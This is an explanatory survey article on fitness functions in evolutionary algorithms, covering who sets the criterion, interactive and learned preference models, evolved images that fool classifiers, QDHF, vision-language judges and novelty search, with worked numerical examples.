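# Fitness functions in evolutionary systems: whether they can be learned or evolved beyond what the programmer fixed

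## What a fitness function does and who sets it

Evolutionary algorithms are programs that search for solutions to a problem through a simplified form of Darwinian evolution. Each keeps a collection of candidate solutions, copies the better ones with small random changes, throws out the rest and repeats the process. Engineers use them to design hardware and robot controllers, and artists use them to make images and music. An antenna designed by one such program flew on NASA's ST5 spacecraft, and Eiben and Smith (2015) describe it in *From Evolutionary Computation to the Evolution of Things* as the first computer-evolved hardware in space.

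A fitness function defines what counts as "better" in an evolutionary system by giving each candidate a score, which the algorithm uses for selection. Usually a person either writes this function in advance or takes its place by looking at the candidates and picking favourites. For decades, researchers in evolutionary art, robotics and artificial life (the study of lifelike processes in software and machines) have tried to hand part of that job to the system, so that the program learns or evolves its own criterion. How far they have succeeded depends partly on what counts as the criterion, because a person's judgement also enters the system in places other than the fitness function.

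### One generation

*On Evolutionary Computer-Generated Art* (Machado and Romero, 2011) explains the procedure with the task of colouring a map in four colours so that no two neighbouring countries match. The program stores each attempt as a string of numbers from 0 to 3, one per country. This string is the genotype, the form in which the program copies and alters a candidate. The coloured map it produces is the phenotype, which the fitness function scores. A map without clashes gets the highest score, and each pair of matching neighbours lowers the score. The population, meaning all the candidates in existence at one time, starts as one hundred random colourings.

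The program first scores the maps, then selects parents by tournament, drawing five candidates at random and keeping the one with the highest score. It repeats this until it has fifty pairs, and a good map may become a parent several times. In 70% of cases, the program cuts both parents' strings at the same random point and swaps the tails to make two mixed offspring; otherwise it copies the parents unchanged. Each number in an offspring's string then has a 1% chance of mutating to a random colour. The hundred offspring replace the hundred old maps, and the cycle repeats until the program finds a map without clashes.

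Selection pressure is how strongly this process favours high scorers. A tournament of five puts fairly strong pressure on the population. In a tournament of one, every candidate would have the same chance of reproducing, whatever its score, so the population would drift.

Eiben and Smith point out that an engineer who moves an evolutionary algorithm from one task to another has to change only the fitness function and the conversion of genotypes into phenotypes. Selection uses only the fitness scores, so a program that colours maps and a program that evolves music can share the same selection code.

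### Fitness in biology and fitness in an algorithm

The word "fitness" comes from biology, where Eiben and Smith call it an observed quantity, an effect of selection and reproduction that a biologist measures afterwards, for example by counting a moth's descendants. In an algorithm, somebody defines fitness beforehand, and it drives selection. A program that evolves map colourings scores each colouring and then uses the scores to select which ones reproduce.

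If biological fitness is just the number of offspring, then "the fittest leave the most offspring" is true by definition. The entry *Fitness* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a wide consensus among philosophers of biology that fitness is instead a propensity to leave offspring, which an unlucky organism may have without ever reproducing. This propensity has proved hard to express as a formula. An organism that leaves two offspring every year has the same yearly average as one that alternates between one and three, yet after two generations the first line has four descendants and the second has three. Whether fitness is the number of offspring or the propensity to leave them, it concerns reproduction, and nobody decides in advance what an organism must be good at.

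The two meanings can also differ within a single program. *Differences in the Concept of Fitness Between Artificial Evolution and Natural Selection* (Lichocki, Keller and Floreano, 2012) argues that an algorithm's "fitness" is a performance score. It matches biological fitness only under proportionate selection, where a candidate with twice the score gets, on average, twice the offspring. The researchers simulated 500 teams of two agents for 1,000 generations. Each agent began with one performance point and could keep it or give it to its partner. The program bred only from the top-scoring fraction of agents, and the researchers tried a hundred different fractions, with thirty runs of each. The scoring never changed, but the fraction affected how much division of labour evolved, with one partner giving up its point so that the other could reproduce.

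### Three images and two functions

Suppose a program evolves images and measures two features of each, symmetry and complexity, on a scale from 0 to 1. The fitness function is a weighted sum:

f(x; w) = w₁ · symmetry(x) + w₂ · complexity(x)

Here x is the candidate and w = (w₁, w₂) is the pair of weights, which add up to 1. Three images in the population have the following features and scores.

| Image | Symmetry | Complexity | Score, w = (0.7, 0.3) | Score, w = (0.5, 0.5) | Score, w = (0.3, 0.7) |
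|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | **0.69** | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.56 | **0.60** | 0.64 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.41 | 0.55 | **0.69** |

The images are the same in every column, so the winner depends only on the weights. A wins when symmetry has more than about 0.56 of the total weight, C wins when it has less than 0.4, and B wins in between. Real systems also use weighted sums. Machado and Romero report that the artist and mathematician Gary Greenfield reduced evolved images to a few regions of flat colour and scored them by a weighted sum of the regions' areas, the lengths of their boundaries and the number of contacts between them.

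A person or a program has to choose the weights w. A higher-order fitness function, M(w), scores the weights, while f scores the images. Suppose a person has compared the three images in pairs and preferred B to A and B to C. M(w) is the number of these choices that f reproduces. The weights (0.7, 0.3) correctly rank B above C but put A above B, so M = 1. The weights (0.3, 0.7) correctly rank B above A but put C above B, so M = 1 again. Equal weights reproduce both choices, so M = 2. A program that searches for the highest M will settle on weights near (0.5, 0.5) without anyone having entered those numbers. In that limited sense the program has found its own fitness function, which gives one exact meaning to the philosopher Margaret Boden's remark that the fitness function may itself evolve. The two recorded choices are the anchor, the fixed human labels against which the changing function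 is checked.

M must be something other than the score f computes. If each image carried its own weights and the program selected images by their scores under those weights, image A would do best with (1, 0) and image C with (0, 1), and both would score 0.9. Scores across the population would rise without any change in the pictures.

No choice of w will make f reward colour, because f does not measure colour. If the system searches over w, the programmer no longer sets the weights but still chooses which features f measures.

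### Where else people decide

A program can only select among candidates that its genotypes can express, so the encoding limits the results before any scoring takes place. Machado and Romero say that the images from an evolutionary art system tend to share a recognizable look, or signature, which comes from the designer's choice of encoding and of mutation and crossover operators. Their own program, NEvAr, builds images from mathematical expressions. It can in theory produce any image, but its images tend to be abstract and look computer-made, and a user needs patience to steer it toward other kinds of images.

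The choice of measurement can matter as much as the choice of goal. Floreano and Urzelai (2000), in *Evolutionary Robots*, describe robots that evolved to chase others and were scored on how quickly they made contact. When the researchers scored the same chasers on how close they stayed to their prey, all of them did badly. The prey was faster, so the good hunters had stopped following it and waited by a wall instead. Distance would have seemed a sensible measure to most people, but it would have selected against this successful strategy.

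The selection rule is a further choice, as the three images show. With weights of (0.7, 0.3), proportionate selection gives A, B and C about 42%, 34% and 25% of the offspring. A tournament between two different images gives A two thirds, B one third and C none. Breeding only from the best gives everything to A. *Artificial selection methods from evolutionary computing show promise for directed evolution* (2022) reports a larger comparison, on populations of simulated organisms over 2,000 cycles of selection. Lexicase selection, one of the rules tested, checks candidates on one task after another in random order and drops those that fall behind. Its best single population was weaker than the best from any other rule, but its populations together covered more tasks. Which rule is better depends on whether one wants a single strong population or a varied collection, which the scores don't determine.

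A candidate's score also depends on the environment in which it is tested. Nelson, Barlow and Doitsidis (2008), in *Fitness functions in evolutionary robotics*, list sensors, motors, training grounds and starting conditions among the ways designers build their own knowledge of a solution into an experiment. Floreano and Urzelai point out that if a robot always starts from the same spot, its score soon reaches the maximum, but its behaviour may fail when it starts anywhere else.

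All these choices leave room for gaming the score, which means scoring well in a way that defeats the fitness function's purpose. If the program in the image example measured complexity by compressed file size, random static mirrored down the middle would score near the top on both features and beat A, B and C under any weights. Johnson (2016), in *Fitness in Evolutionary Art and Music*, describes a real case in which Machado and colleagues tried to evolve pictures of faces by scoring images with face-detection software. Many of the evolved images look nothing like faces and scored well because of flaws in the detector.

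An unexpected solution can still do what the designer wanted. Floreano and Urzelai evolved a small robot to collect ping-pong balls, although its sensors could barely tell a ball from a wall. The best robots drove backwards until they detected something, then turned on the spot so that several sensors swept across it in turn, which gave them enough information to tell balls from walls. Nobody had planned this strategy, but the robots did pick up balls. Whether a solution counts as gaming depends on the designer's purpose, which the formula may not capture. Johnson, for example, finds the faceless "faces" more interesting as art than real likenesses would have been.

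### Explicit and implicit fitness functions

Roboticists have a scale for how much of the solution a designer writes into the fitness function. Floreano and Urzelai define it by how many constraints a person explicitly imposes on selection. As a rough indicator, they count the function's components, and a function with more components is more explicit.

They compare two imaginary functions for a walking robot. One is 2a + bd, where a rewards the legs for swinging at a frequency the designer has chosen, b is the distance covered, and d is the reading of a sensor under the belly, which is high while the robot stays off the floor. The other is c + d, where c is the current going to the motors. The longer function can produce a specific, efficient gait, but it may need more generations and a larger population, as well as equipment for measuring distance. The shorter function rewards the robot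 only for moving its legs and keeping its belly off the floor. It works on many kinds of robot without adjustment, but it may well produce one that moves its legs without going anywhere.

In *Implicit Fitness Functions for Evolving a Drawing Robot*, Bird, Husbands and colleagues (2008) distinguish explicit fitness functions, which reward particular elements of behaviour, such as driving in a straight line, from implicit ones, which reward completing a task by any means. Nelson and colleagues similarly sort fitness functions into seven classes by how much prior knowledge they contain. The classes range from functions that compare the robot's responses with known correct answers to "aggregate" functions, which record only success or failure, for instance by counting the objects a robot has brought to its nest by the end of a trial.

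The argument for implicit functions is that explicit ones mostly refine a strategy the designer already had in mind. But on a hard task, probably none of the initial random controllers will bring even one object to the nest. They all score zero, so selection can't favor any of them and evolution never starts, which roboticists call the bootstrap problem. Nelson and colleagues suggest using a more detailed function until the robots have some slight competence, then scoring only success or failure as the robots compete against each other. According to Floreano and Urzelai, explicit functions are also difficult to design because each added component must be weighted and combined with the rest, which designers mostly do by trial and error.

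An implicit fitness function in this sense is still a formula that somebody wrote. Implicit selection goes further and uses no score, leaving candidates to survive or copy themselves in a simulated world. Floreano and Urzelai place such worlds at the far end of the same scale, citing artificial organisms that reproduce whenever their energy passes a threshold.

### What artists and musicians have used

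Evolutionary art is useful for comparing the alternatives because there is no agreed formula for a good picture. *Fitness in Evolutionary Art and Music* (Johnson, 2012) classifies systems by the basis of their fitness, covering the papers from the 2003 to 2011 EvoMusArt workshops, the main meeting on the subject. The extended survey of 2016 added another year and work from outside the workshops, and split one category in two. A paper can count under more than one category.

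| Basis of fitness | Where the judgement comes from | Papers, 2003–2011 | Papers, extended survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic measure | A formula, usually the designer's | 29 | 41 |
| Human interaction | People who rate or react to candidates | 27 | 56 |
| Corpus or example | Existing works | 20 | 8 (corpus), 11 (seeds and targets) |
| Endogenous | Interactions within an artificial environment | 18 | 22 |
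| Critics | Evaluators that develop alongside the works | 7 | 10 |

Aesthetic measures ranked first in the workshop papers, but human interaction did in the wider collection. The categories are also not sharply separated. For example, Johnson describes a music system that scores pieces by a statistical law chosen by the designer, with parameters tuned so that a collection of existing music scores highly. In the notation above, a person fixed the form of f, and w was fitted to the collection.

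Johnson sees a drawback in each of the first three bases. A fixed measure can never favour a work that is good in a way its designer did not anticipate. People can change their minds during a run and reward surprises, but sorting through hundreds of poor candidates is tedious. A function learned from a corpus offers no guidance on how to go beyond it. The endogenous systems mostly do not aim at better works. The artist decides which interactions to set up, and the audience watches what unfolds. Johnson suspects that even a system with critics must at some point "cash out" in an aesthetic measure that someone has chosen.

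### Four cases

For the question of who sets the criterion, Johnson's headings reduce to four cases, and the three images can illustrate each of them.

The programmer writes the fitness function f and sets w before the run, and both stay fixed during it. Taylor (1999), in *Creativity in Evolution*, observes that populations under such a function move towards a predefined peak and generally stay there once they reach it.

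When a criterion is learned from people, the programmer chooses the features and the form of f, and human choices determine the weights w, as when B's two victories led to equal weights. A person can also replace the formula by picking the parents directly in each generation.

*The criterion can change during the run under a fixed higher-order criterion.* The weights, or the whole evaluator, change while the images evolve, but M stays the same. This category also includes populations that evolve against each other. A candidate's score depends on its current opponents, so the standard changes every generation. Taylor notes, however, that the contestants are generally still playing a game whose rules somebody specified, with no chance to develop a different one.

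*No stated criterion.* There is neither f nor w. Images would copy themselves in a world with limited room, and whichever kind copied itself more successfully would become common. Taylor's examples include Tierra, a world of self-copying computer programs. As in biology, an observer works out fitness afterwards from the number of descendants. The programmer still decides what the inhabitants compete for, how copying works and which interactions are possible.

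## Human taste as the criterion, chosen by hand and then learned

A person can pick the better of two pictures even when nobody can write down what makes a picture good. Interactive evolution relies on this by letting a person choose the parents of each generation. The biologist Richard Dawkins popularised the method with his biomorphs, branching figures drawn by a program from numerical genes. *Evolving Art* (Machado, 2019) traces the field back to the first Artificial Life conference in 1987, where Dawkins presented the biomorphs. At about the same time, the artist William Latham was evolving sculptural forms without a computer, using a large sheet of paper, a die and a drawing procedure. *Promoting Creative Design in Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (Kowaliw, Dorin and McCormack, 2011) calls Latham's work arguably the first case of interactive evolution.

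### Selection by eye

*Artificial Evolution for Computer Graphics* (Sims, 1991) extended the method to full-colour images. Each genotype is a formula that computes the colour of every pixel from its coordinates. A mutation can change a number in the formula, swap one function for another or wrap the whole formula in a new function, so the formulas can grow and the range of possible images has no fixed limit. The user sees a grid of small pictures, picks one or two and gets a new grid of their mutated offspring. Users don't have to read the formulas, and Sims reports that they usually gave up trying. Interesting images often took at least 10 to 40 generations, while simulated plants, which grow from a fixed set of 21 genes, took 5 to 20.

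Sims's program also did some of the selecting. It estimated how long each formula would take to compute and discarded the slow ones before anyone saw them.

A person can compare only a few pictures at once. Sims used populations of 20 to 40, while genetic algorithms with a written fitness function usually had 100 to 1,000 or more. A session of 40 generations with 40 pictures each produces 1,600 pictures, while an algorithm with a population of 1,000 scores 2,000 candidates in two generations. Sims thought this was acceptable for art, because many different images may please a user and there is no single best one.

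Choosing by hand tires people even when populations are small. In *An evolutionary model of animats with VLM-based subjective evaluation*, Miyazaki, Arita and Suzuki (2026) had nine students breed simulated soft robots, each making 600 choices between two robots. The students generally found the task interesting, but by the end they tended to be more tired and less able to concentrate. Researchers have tried many remedies, and Kowaliw and colleagues list programs that learn to predict the user's judgement and programs that let an artist edit the genotypes directly. Their own program searches for unusual images to offer the user, and users rated it as more creative than a version that searched at random. Kowaliw and colleagues nevertheless thought that, with the technology of the time, a person generally had to remain involved.

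Taste also shifts during a run. Machado, Romero and Manaris (2007), in *Experiments in Computational Aesthetics*, observe that tired users judge less consistently, and that a user who is bored with one kind of image may start to reward novelty over beauty. If a user picks image A over C early on and C over A an hour later, no single pair of weights can reproduce both choices. This is a problem for a program that has to learn from the whole record, but not for interactive evolution, where the program only follows the latest choice.

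### Picbreeder and the cost of a fixed target

Sims noticed that users can either select whatever comes closer to a goal they have in mind or follow the most interesting pictures wherever these lead. Users of Picbreeder, a website on which people breed images together, mostly do the second. A user breeds a small set of pictures for as long as they like and publishes the result, and anyone can continue from a published image. A network of simple mathematical functions draws each picture by taking each pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre and returning a shade of grey. The networks start small and grow as mutations add functions and connections. Users have found pictures that look like a butterfly, a car, a dolphin and a skull. The skull took 74 generations to evolve, and its ancestors included pictures resembling a crescent, a doughnut and a dish.

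Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tested what happens when such a discovery becomes a goal. They took six Picbreeder images as targets and ran Picbreeder's own algorithm towards each, with a formula replacing the users' selections. The formula compares a candidate with the target at 128 × 128 pixels, by shade and by the change in shade between neighbouring pixels. A perfect match scores 1, and a run succeeded if it scored above 0.75. Each target had 20 runs of up to 30,000 generations, with a population of 150 instead of Picbreeder's 15.

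To check the formula, the researchers first gave the program the correct network for the easiest target and let it evolve only the five connection weights. This worked in 19 of 20 runs, with a median of 135 generations. The program did much worse when it had to evolve the networks as well.

| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful runs out of 20 | Average generations in successful runs | Functions in the original network | Functions in the re-evolved network |
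|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 14 | 3,774 | 6 | 19.5 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 3,500 | 7 | 20.3 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 4,840 | 10 | 18 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | – | 9 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | – | 25 | – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | – | 23 | – |

Each failed run for the Skull scored about 4.5 million images. The line of descent that produced the original involved about 1,100.

Woolley and Stanley attribute the failures to how little the targets resemble their ancestors. The user who found the Eye began with about seven generations of pictures that look nothing like an eye. The formula gives such pictures low scores, so the program discards them. The one run that reached the Eye went through pictures that already resembled it, improving the likeness piece by piece. Each small repair adds structure, which would also explain why the re-evolved networks are so much larger than the originals.

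The formula can be criticised as a crude measure of likeness. The researchers reply that a better measure would do even worse, because it would penalise the necessary ancestors more reliably. That is plausible, but they did not try a second measure.

The choice of targets also favours Picbreeder. Its users came across the skull without looking for it, and the researchers made it a target afterwards. The paper concedes that even a person could hardly breed the skull again from scratch, and suggests judging Picbreeder by its steady supply of interesting images instead. But that compares finding one particular image with finding any interesting image, which is much easier. The experiment shows that likeness to a goal can be a poor guide to reaching it, but not that fixed fitness functions fail in general, since a fixed function could also reward interesting pictures of any kind or, as in novelty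 search, pictures that differ from earlier ones.

The skull could not have evolved without the crescent and the doughnut, which users picked for their own appeal. A program that learned people's taste only from the finished, published images would have no basis for scoring these ancestors highly.

### Turning choices into weights

Sims had already suggested saving the choices from many sessions and building a system that could generalise from them. The usual tool for this today is a preference model, a fitness function f whose weights a program adjusts until f predicts what people choose. It turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

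P(B preferred to A) = sigmoid(f(B) − f(A)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and the probability approaches 1 as B's lead grows. After each choice, the program moves the weights in the direction that makes the choice more probable:

new w = old w + step × (1 − P) × (features of the winner − features of the loser)

The factor 1 − P makes the correction large when the choice was a surprise and small when the model already expected it.

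Suppose the weights for symmetry and complexity are (0.5, 0.5), and a user looks at images A and B and picks B.

1. The scores are f(A) = 0.55 and f(B) = 0.60, so P = sigmoid(0.05), or about 0.51.
2. The shortfall 1 − P is about 0.49.
3. B's features minus A's are (0.5 − 0.9, 0.7 − 0.2) = (−0.4, 0.5).
4. With a step of size 1, the new weights are (0.5, 0.5) + 0.49 × (−0.4, 0.5), or about (0.31, 0.74).

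The weights no longer add up to exactly 1, but this doesn't affect the ranking. The table shows the scores before and after this update, and after a second one in which the user also picks B over C.

| Image | Before any choice | After B over A | After B over C as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| B | **0.60** | 0.67 | **0.68** |
| C | 0.55 | **0.73** | 0.67 |

After the user chooses B over A, the model ranks C first, although the user has never seen it. B has less symmetry and more complexity than A, and C goes further in both directions, so an update in B's favour helps C more. A user who chose B for its complexity may like C even more, in which case the program has found something the user wanted but had not asked for. But the choice fits equally well with a taste for a balance between the two features. The user in the earlier example preferred B to C, so the model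 is wrong for that user until the second choice corrects it.

More comparisons of the same kind would not help. If the user compares only A with B and picks B three times, the weights become about (−0.03, 1.16). Symmetry then slightly lowers an image's score, although the user has never shown a dislike of it.

Evolution then pushes the model further beyond the images the user has judged, because it searches for whatever scores highest. Under the weights (0.31, 0.74), an image with full symmetry and full complexity gets the highest possible score, 1.05, far above that of any image the user has judged. Mirrored static scores almost as high.

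One way to limit the damage is to keep many possible sets of weights and ask the user about the cases they rank differently. *QUIVER* (Burnat, 2026) does this inside an evolutionary algorithm, using the same sigmoid formula. In the three-image example, if all the ways of dividing the weight between symmetry and complexity that put B above A are equally likely, about 72% of them put C above B and 28% put B above C. For A against C, the split is 90 to 10. The split between B and C is closer to even, so that pair is the most useful to show next, and it is the comparison that corrected the model above.

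Burnat's program also considers how much effort each question takes to answer. It can ask the person to choose between two candidates, or to say how much one quality would have to change before the two were equally good, which is harder to answer but gives more information. On an easy test problem, 80% of its questions were simple choices. On a hard one, the share of the second kind rose to 35%, and on such problems its final recommendations fell short of the ideal by about 25% less than those of the methods he compared it with. The decision-makers were simulated, so it remains unclear how well the program works with people who get tired or change their minds.

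### First attempts to learn taste

Researchers tried to learn taste from interactive sessions soon after Sims. In *Towards Automated Artificial Evolution for Computer-generated Images*, Baluja, Pomerleau and Jochem (1994) trained neural networks of five designs on images from interactive sessions to predict a user's preferences, then used the networks to score images. The method worked badly. Machado and colleagues report that the best network had an error of 0.20 on images it had not been trained on, compared with 0.24 for random scores with the same overall distribution.

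They argue that the task is hard because people rate images inconsistently and because no set of rated images that is practical to collect covers everything the program can produce. They also doubt that success would have been very useful, since a network that copied the user's ratings perfectly would probably lead evolution back to images like the ones the user had already bred.

In *Modelling human preference in evolutionary art*, Ekárt, Sharma and Chalakov recorded how scores from four existing formulas for aesthetic value changed while four people, computer scientists and graphic designers, bred images by picking two out of nine. One formula divides the complexity of the image by the complexity of the expression behind it, so it rewards complex images produced by simple expressions. Its score rose steadily when computer scientists did the picking but showed no clear trend for the designers.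 No single formula described everyone, but when the researchers combined this one with another that measures variety in brightness, the best available trade-offs between the two mostly improved over the generations for both groups. They then used the pair as a fitness function to continue evolution without the user, starting from the image the user had reached.

This needs far less data than a neural network, because users' choices only select among formulas someone had already written. But there were only four users, and the two scores that rose while they were choosing may not have been the reason for their choices. Ekárt and colleagues show the resulting images but do not report whether the users liked them.

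Machado and colleagues avoided ratings by training a neural network to distinguish 3,322 paintings by well-known artists, including Cézanne and van Gogh, from images that their program NEvAr had generated at random. The labels recorded only where each image came from, so they did not depend on anyone's mood. They then used evolution to search for images that the network would classify as paintings.

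A plain yes or no would have run into the bootstrap problem, so the network had two outputs between 0 and 1, one for "painting" (O₁) and one for "made by NEvAr" (O₂), and the researchers trained it in a way that left room for values in between. The fitness function was

fitness = 10 × ((1 + O₁ − O₂) / 2)²

An image that barely counts as a painting, with outputs of 0.7 and 0.3, scores 4.9. In *Expression-Based Evolution of Faces*, Machado, Correia and Romero (2012) had the same problem with an off-the-shelf face detector and solved it by building a graded score from the detector's intermediate results.

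### Images that fool the evaluator

Evolution quickly produced images that the painting classifier scored highly, with the best image above 4.9 from the fourth generation on and above 9 from the tenth. But the images were not convincing paintings. The random images had mostly been very simple or very noisy, so the network could tell paintings from them largely by intermediate complexity, which the evolved images also had.

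Machado and colleagues explain the mechanism with an imaginary classifier that measures only two features, x and y. Paintings lie around the point (4, 3) and the program's own images around (6, 4), so the rule "x below 5.5 is a painting" separates them perfectly. Evolution may then produce images near x = 4, as intended, but it may also overshoot to x = 1. Because the rule ignores y, an image at (0, 10) also passes, even though it is about 8 units from the paintings and the program's original images were only about 2 units away. The rule is unreliable in regions where the classifier had no examples, and a search for high scores is likely to end up in one of them.

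Test scores do little to predict this problem. Correia, Machado and colleagues, in *Feature selection and novelty in computational aesthetics*, repeated the experiment with 25,000 paintings and 25,000 random images. They trained two versions of the classifier, each with a different method of selecting image features. Both classified all 5,000 test images correctly. In the first round of evolution, the program produced 1,165 images that the first version misclassified as paintings and 1,451 that the second did. The perfect scores showed only that the classifiers worked on images from the same two sources as the training data, while selection favored images unlike those.

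Both groups then used the failures as training data. They added the evolved images to the "made by the program" set, retrained the classifier and restarted evolution against the new version. The paintings stayed fixed while the set of counterexamples grew or changed, so the fitness function was different in every round.

Retraining closes the particular gap that evolution has just used. In the two-feature example, retraining with a few images at x = 1 would change the rule to "x between 2.5 and 5.5". To test the effect on the real classifier, Machado and colleagues compared its first and eleventh-round versions on three sets of images used to train neither version.

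| Test images | Classified as paintings, round 1 | Classified as paintings, round 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 masterpieces by other artists | 99.7% | 96.9% |
| 947 paintings from an image search | 96.4% | 90.9% |
| 278 favourites that students had bred with NEvAr | 18.0% | 10.1% |

The later classifier was better at rejecting the program's images and somewhat worse at accepting real paintings. The last row also shows that its criterion was far from human taste. People had bred those 278 images by eye and liked them enough to submit them to a gallery, yet the retrained classifier rejected nine out of ten. It had learned to recognise NEvAr's style and penalise it regardless of the picture's quality.

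Machado and colleagues argue that the process must eventually lead, if erratically, to images that resemble the paintings, because each round rules out another way of being wrong. This assumes that the classifier and the evolutionary program can always keep up with each other. Correia and colleagues ran eleven rounds, and evolution fooled both classifiers in every one. The number of images that did so varied, with a low of 70 in the tenth round for one version and 1,184 in the eleventh. The style changed from round to round, as the researchers intended, but they report that the images do not look like the paintings. Evolution instead found images that were unusual for the program. These results don't support the claim by Machado and colleagues, though eleven rounds can't refute a claim about the long run.

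Retraining may work better where the target is narrow. Machado reports that face detectors improved significantly after being trained on the images without faces that had fooled them. Whether a picture shows a face is a matter of fact, and a person can label each failure at a glance. When the target is taste, someone has to decide whether each strange high-scoring image is a failure or a discovery.

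### Learning what counts as different

*Quality Diversity through Human Feedback* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses human judgement to learn which differences between candidates matter. A model that learns only one scale from "worse" to "better" pushes every candidate towards the same top end. The method (QDHF), first released in 2023, builds on quality-diversity algorithms, which divide the range of possible candidates into cells and keep the best one found in each. Normally a programmer has to choose in advance the dimensions that define the cells, which for walking robots might be height and number of legs.

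QDHF learns them from questions of the form "Is the first image more like the second or the third?" A projection turns each candidate into a short list of numbers, z, which serve as its coordinates. If the answer is "the second", training reduces the loss

L = max(0, m + D(z₁, z₂) − D(z₁, z₃))

Here D is distance and m is a margin. The loss is zero when the second image is at least m closer to the first than the third is. Suppose a person says that image B is more like A than like C. Measured by symmetry and complexity, B is 0.64 from A and 0.36 from C. With m = 0.1 the loss is 0.1 + 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.38, and training changes the projection to bring A closer to B and move C away from B. The person answers further questions as the program finds better candidates, because dimensions learned from random early candidates may not describe later ones well.

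Ding and colleagues first tested QDHF on tasks where the right dimensions were known, so a formula could replace the human feedback. In one task, the algorithm had to find good joint settings that put the tip of a robot arm in as many places as possible, and the score combined the quality of the solutions with the number of places covered. Counting every solution found during the search, QDHF scored 72.5 out of 100, against 74.8 for an algorithm that had the true dimensions and 53.0 for the best method that learned dimensions without feedback. In a maze task, the corresponding scores were 42.0, 42.7 and 40.0. QDHF did less well when only the final collection was counted. In the maze, its final collection scored 22.5, about half the score achieved with the true dimensions and no better than some of the simpler methods.

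The last test used Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text prompts. QDHF searched for varied images that fit the same prompt, and the researchers compared its results with the best-fitting images from an equal number of random attempts. In a blind study with 50 people, 58.4% preferred the QDHF set and 31.9% the other, while 66.7% found the QDHF set more varied and 24.8% the other. For prompts that combine two objects, such as a brown car and a red clock, 52.8% judged the QDHF set more accurate and 40.6% the other.

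In these runs, the answers came from DreamSim, a model trained on human judgements of similarity, rather than from people. The researchers also used DreamSim to measure how varied the results were, so the large gain on that measure was to be expected, and the user study is better evidence. A fixed model scored quality by how well each image fit its prompt, so human judgement did not affect that score during the search.

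### A vision-language model as the judge

Training a preference model requires many choices from the people whose taste it is meant to copy. A vision-language model, which takes pictures and text as input and answers in text, may not need those choices because it has already learned how people describe what they see. A programmer can give it the criterion in a single word.

Miyazaki and colleagues tried this with the soft robots that their students had also bred. Each robot, or animat, is a body of up to 7 × 7 blocks, some of which expand and contract to make it move. For each comparison, the program placed a row of four snapshots of one robot above a row of four snapshots of another and asked Gemma 3, a small open model from Google, which moved more "adorably". The other runs used "weirdly", "solemnly", "dynamically" and "motionlessly". The prompt told the model to describe the shapes and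 define the word before answering. The program then swapped the rows and asked again, and counted the answer only if the model picked the same robot both times. The winners became parents in a population of 30, which evolved for 50 generations. The researchers did five runs for each word.

The model exerted selection pressure, since the populations became much more uniform under every word than under random selection. When the same model compared robots from the first and last generations, it chose the later robot more often. For "adorably" and "solemnly", though, swapping the two changed its choice almost as often as it chose the later robot.

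The effective criterion differed somewhat from the word in the prompt. When the researchers asked the model to name the quality behind each decision, it answered "fluidity" 46% of the time for "adorably". "Solemnly" and "motionlessly" both produced nearly square bodies that hardly moved, and the model often cited regularity and continuity to justify its decisions for both words. A programmer who gives such a system a word does not know which visible features it will reward until the robots have evolved.

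To compare the model with people, the researchers gave the students the same starting populations and pairs as the model for three of the words. In the first generation, the students and the model agreed on 43% of the pairs for "adorably", 56% for "solemnly" and 62% for "weirdly", compared with 50% expected by chance. Each figure rests on 90 choices by three students, so only the one for "weirdly" is clearly above chance. The comparison was hard because the first robots were random assemblages that gave little reason to prefer one over another, and because the students worked in Japanese while the model's prompt was in English.

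After 20 generations the results were more alike than these figures suggest. "Solemnly" led to nearly square bodies in both cases, though the students' were dense and the model's often hollow. "Weirdly" led to bodies that spread wide open. For "adorably", the students bred shapes that reminded them of animal faces and small animals, while the model's robots either walked on something like legs or bounced like blobs. Many noisy preferences can push evolution in a similar direction even when the individual choices often differ. But the researchers judged the similarity themselves from three runs per word, and the students never rated the model's robots.

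### Beyond the taste in the training data

A learned criterion easily goes beyond its training examples. One choice was enough to rank the unseen image C first, and the painting classifiers led NEvAr to styles it had not produced before. Someone other than the trained evaluator has to judge whether the new images are better. In the painting experiments, the researchers themselves described the images, and the model that selected the soft robots was also used to assess their progress. Ding and colleagues asked independent people, who mostly preferred the new images. That gain came from a wider choice of pictures, which suited more of people's existing tastes.

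A fixed preference model also misses the changes in users' taste that occur during interactive evolution. Picbreeder's users did not know they would like the skull until the crescent and the doughnut had led to it, and a bored user starts to look for something else. The model keeps rewarding the preferences it learned from past choices unless someone supplies new ones.

Machado raises the related problem that users can no longer express themselves through a system once its scoring is fully automatic. His group therefore lets the user design the fitness function. In their program Photogrowth, simulated ants paint a version of a picture, and the user sets preferences for how the ants should behave and what the painting should look like. The program turns these preferences into a fitness function and scores the candidates itself, so the user can still change the criterion without having to look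 through thousands of images.

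## Scoring novelty, surprise and invented measures

A program can score candidates against its own history instead of learning its criterion from people. A result that scores high the first time then scores low when it recurs. The programmer writes a general rule such as "reward what is new", and what the run has already produced determines which candidates satisfy it.

### Novelty search

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, removed the goal from the fitness function altogether. Their algorithm, novelty search, describes each candidate by its behaviour, a list of numbers recorded while the candidate runs. It keeps an archive of behaviours that were unusual when they first appeared, and scores a candidate by its average distance from the most similar behaviours in the archive and the current population:

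ρ(x) = (1/k) · [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Here μ₁ to μₖ are the k behaviours closest to x, and the researcher chooses k. A candidate that scores above a set threshold enters the archive.

Suppose that robots explore a maze and novelty search scores each one by the average distance from where it stops to the k = 2 nearest stopping points in an archive of earlier robots. The archive contains (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). A robot that stops at (1, 1) is 1 unit from each of its two nearest points, so it scores 1. A robot that stops at (4, 4) is 5 units from each of its two nearest points, so it scores 5 and novelty search selects it. If the goal is at (1, 3), a fitness function based on distance to the goal would select the first robot because it is closer, even if a wall stood in the way. Once (4, 4) is in the archive, the next robot to stop there scores only (0 + 5) / 2 = 2.5.

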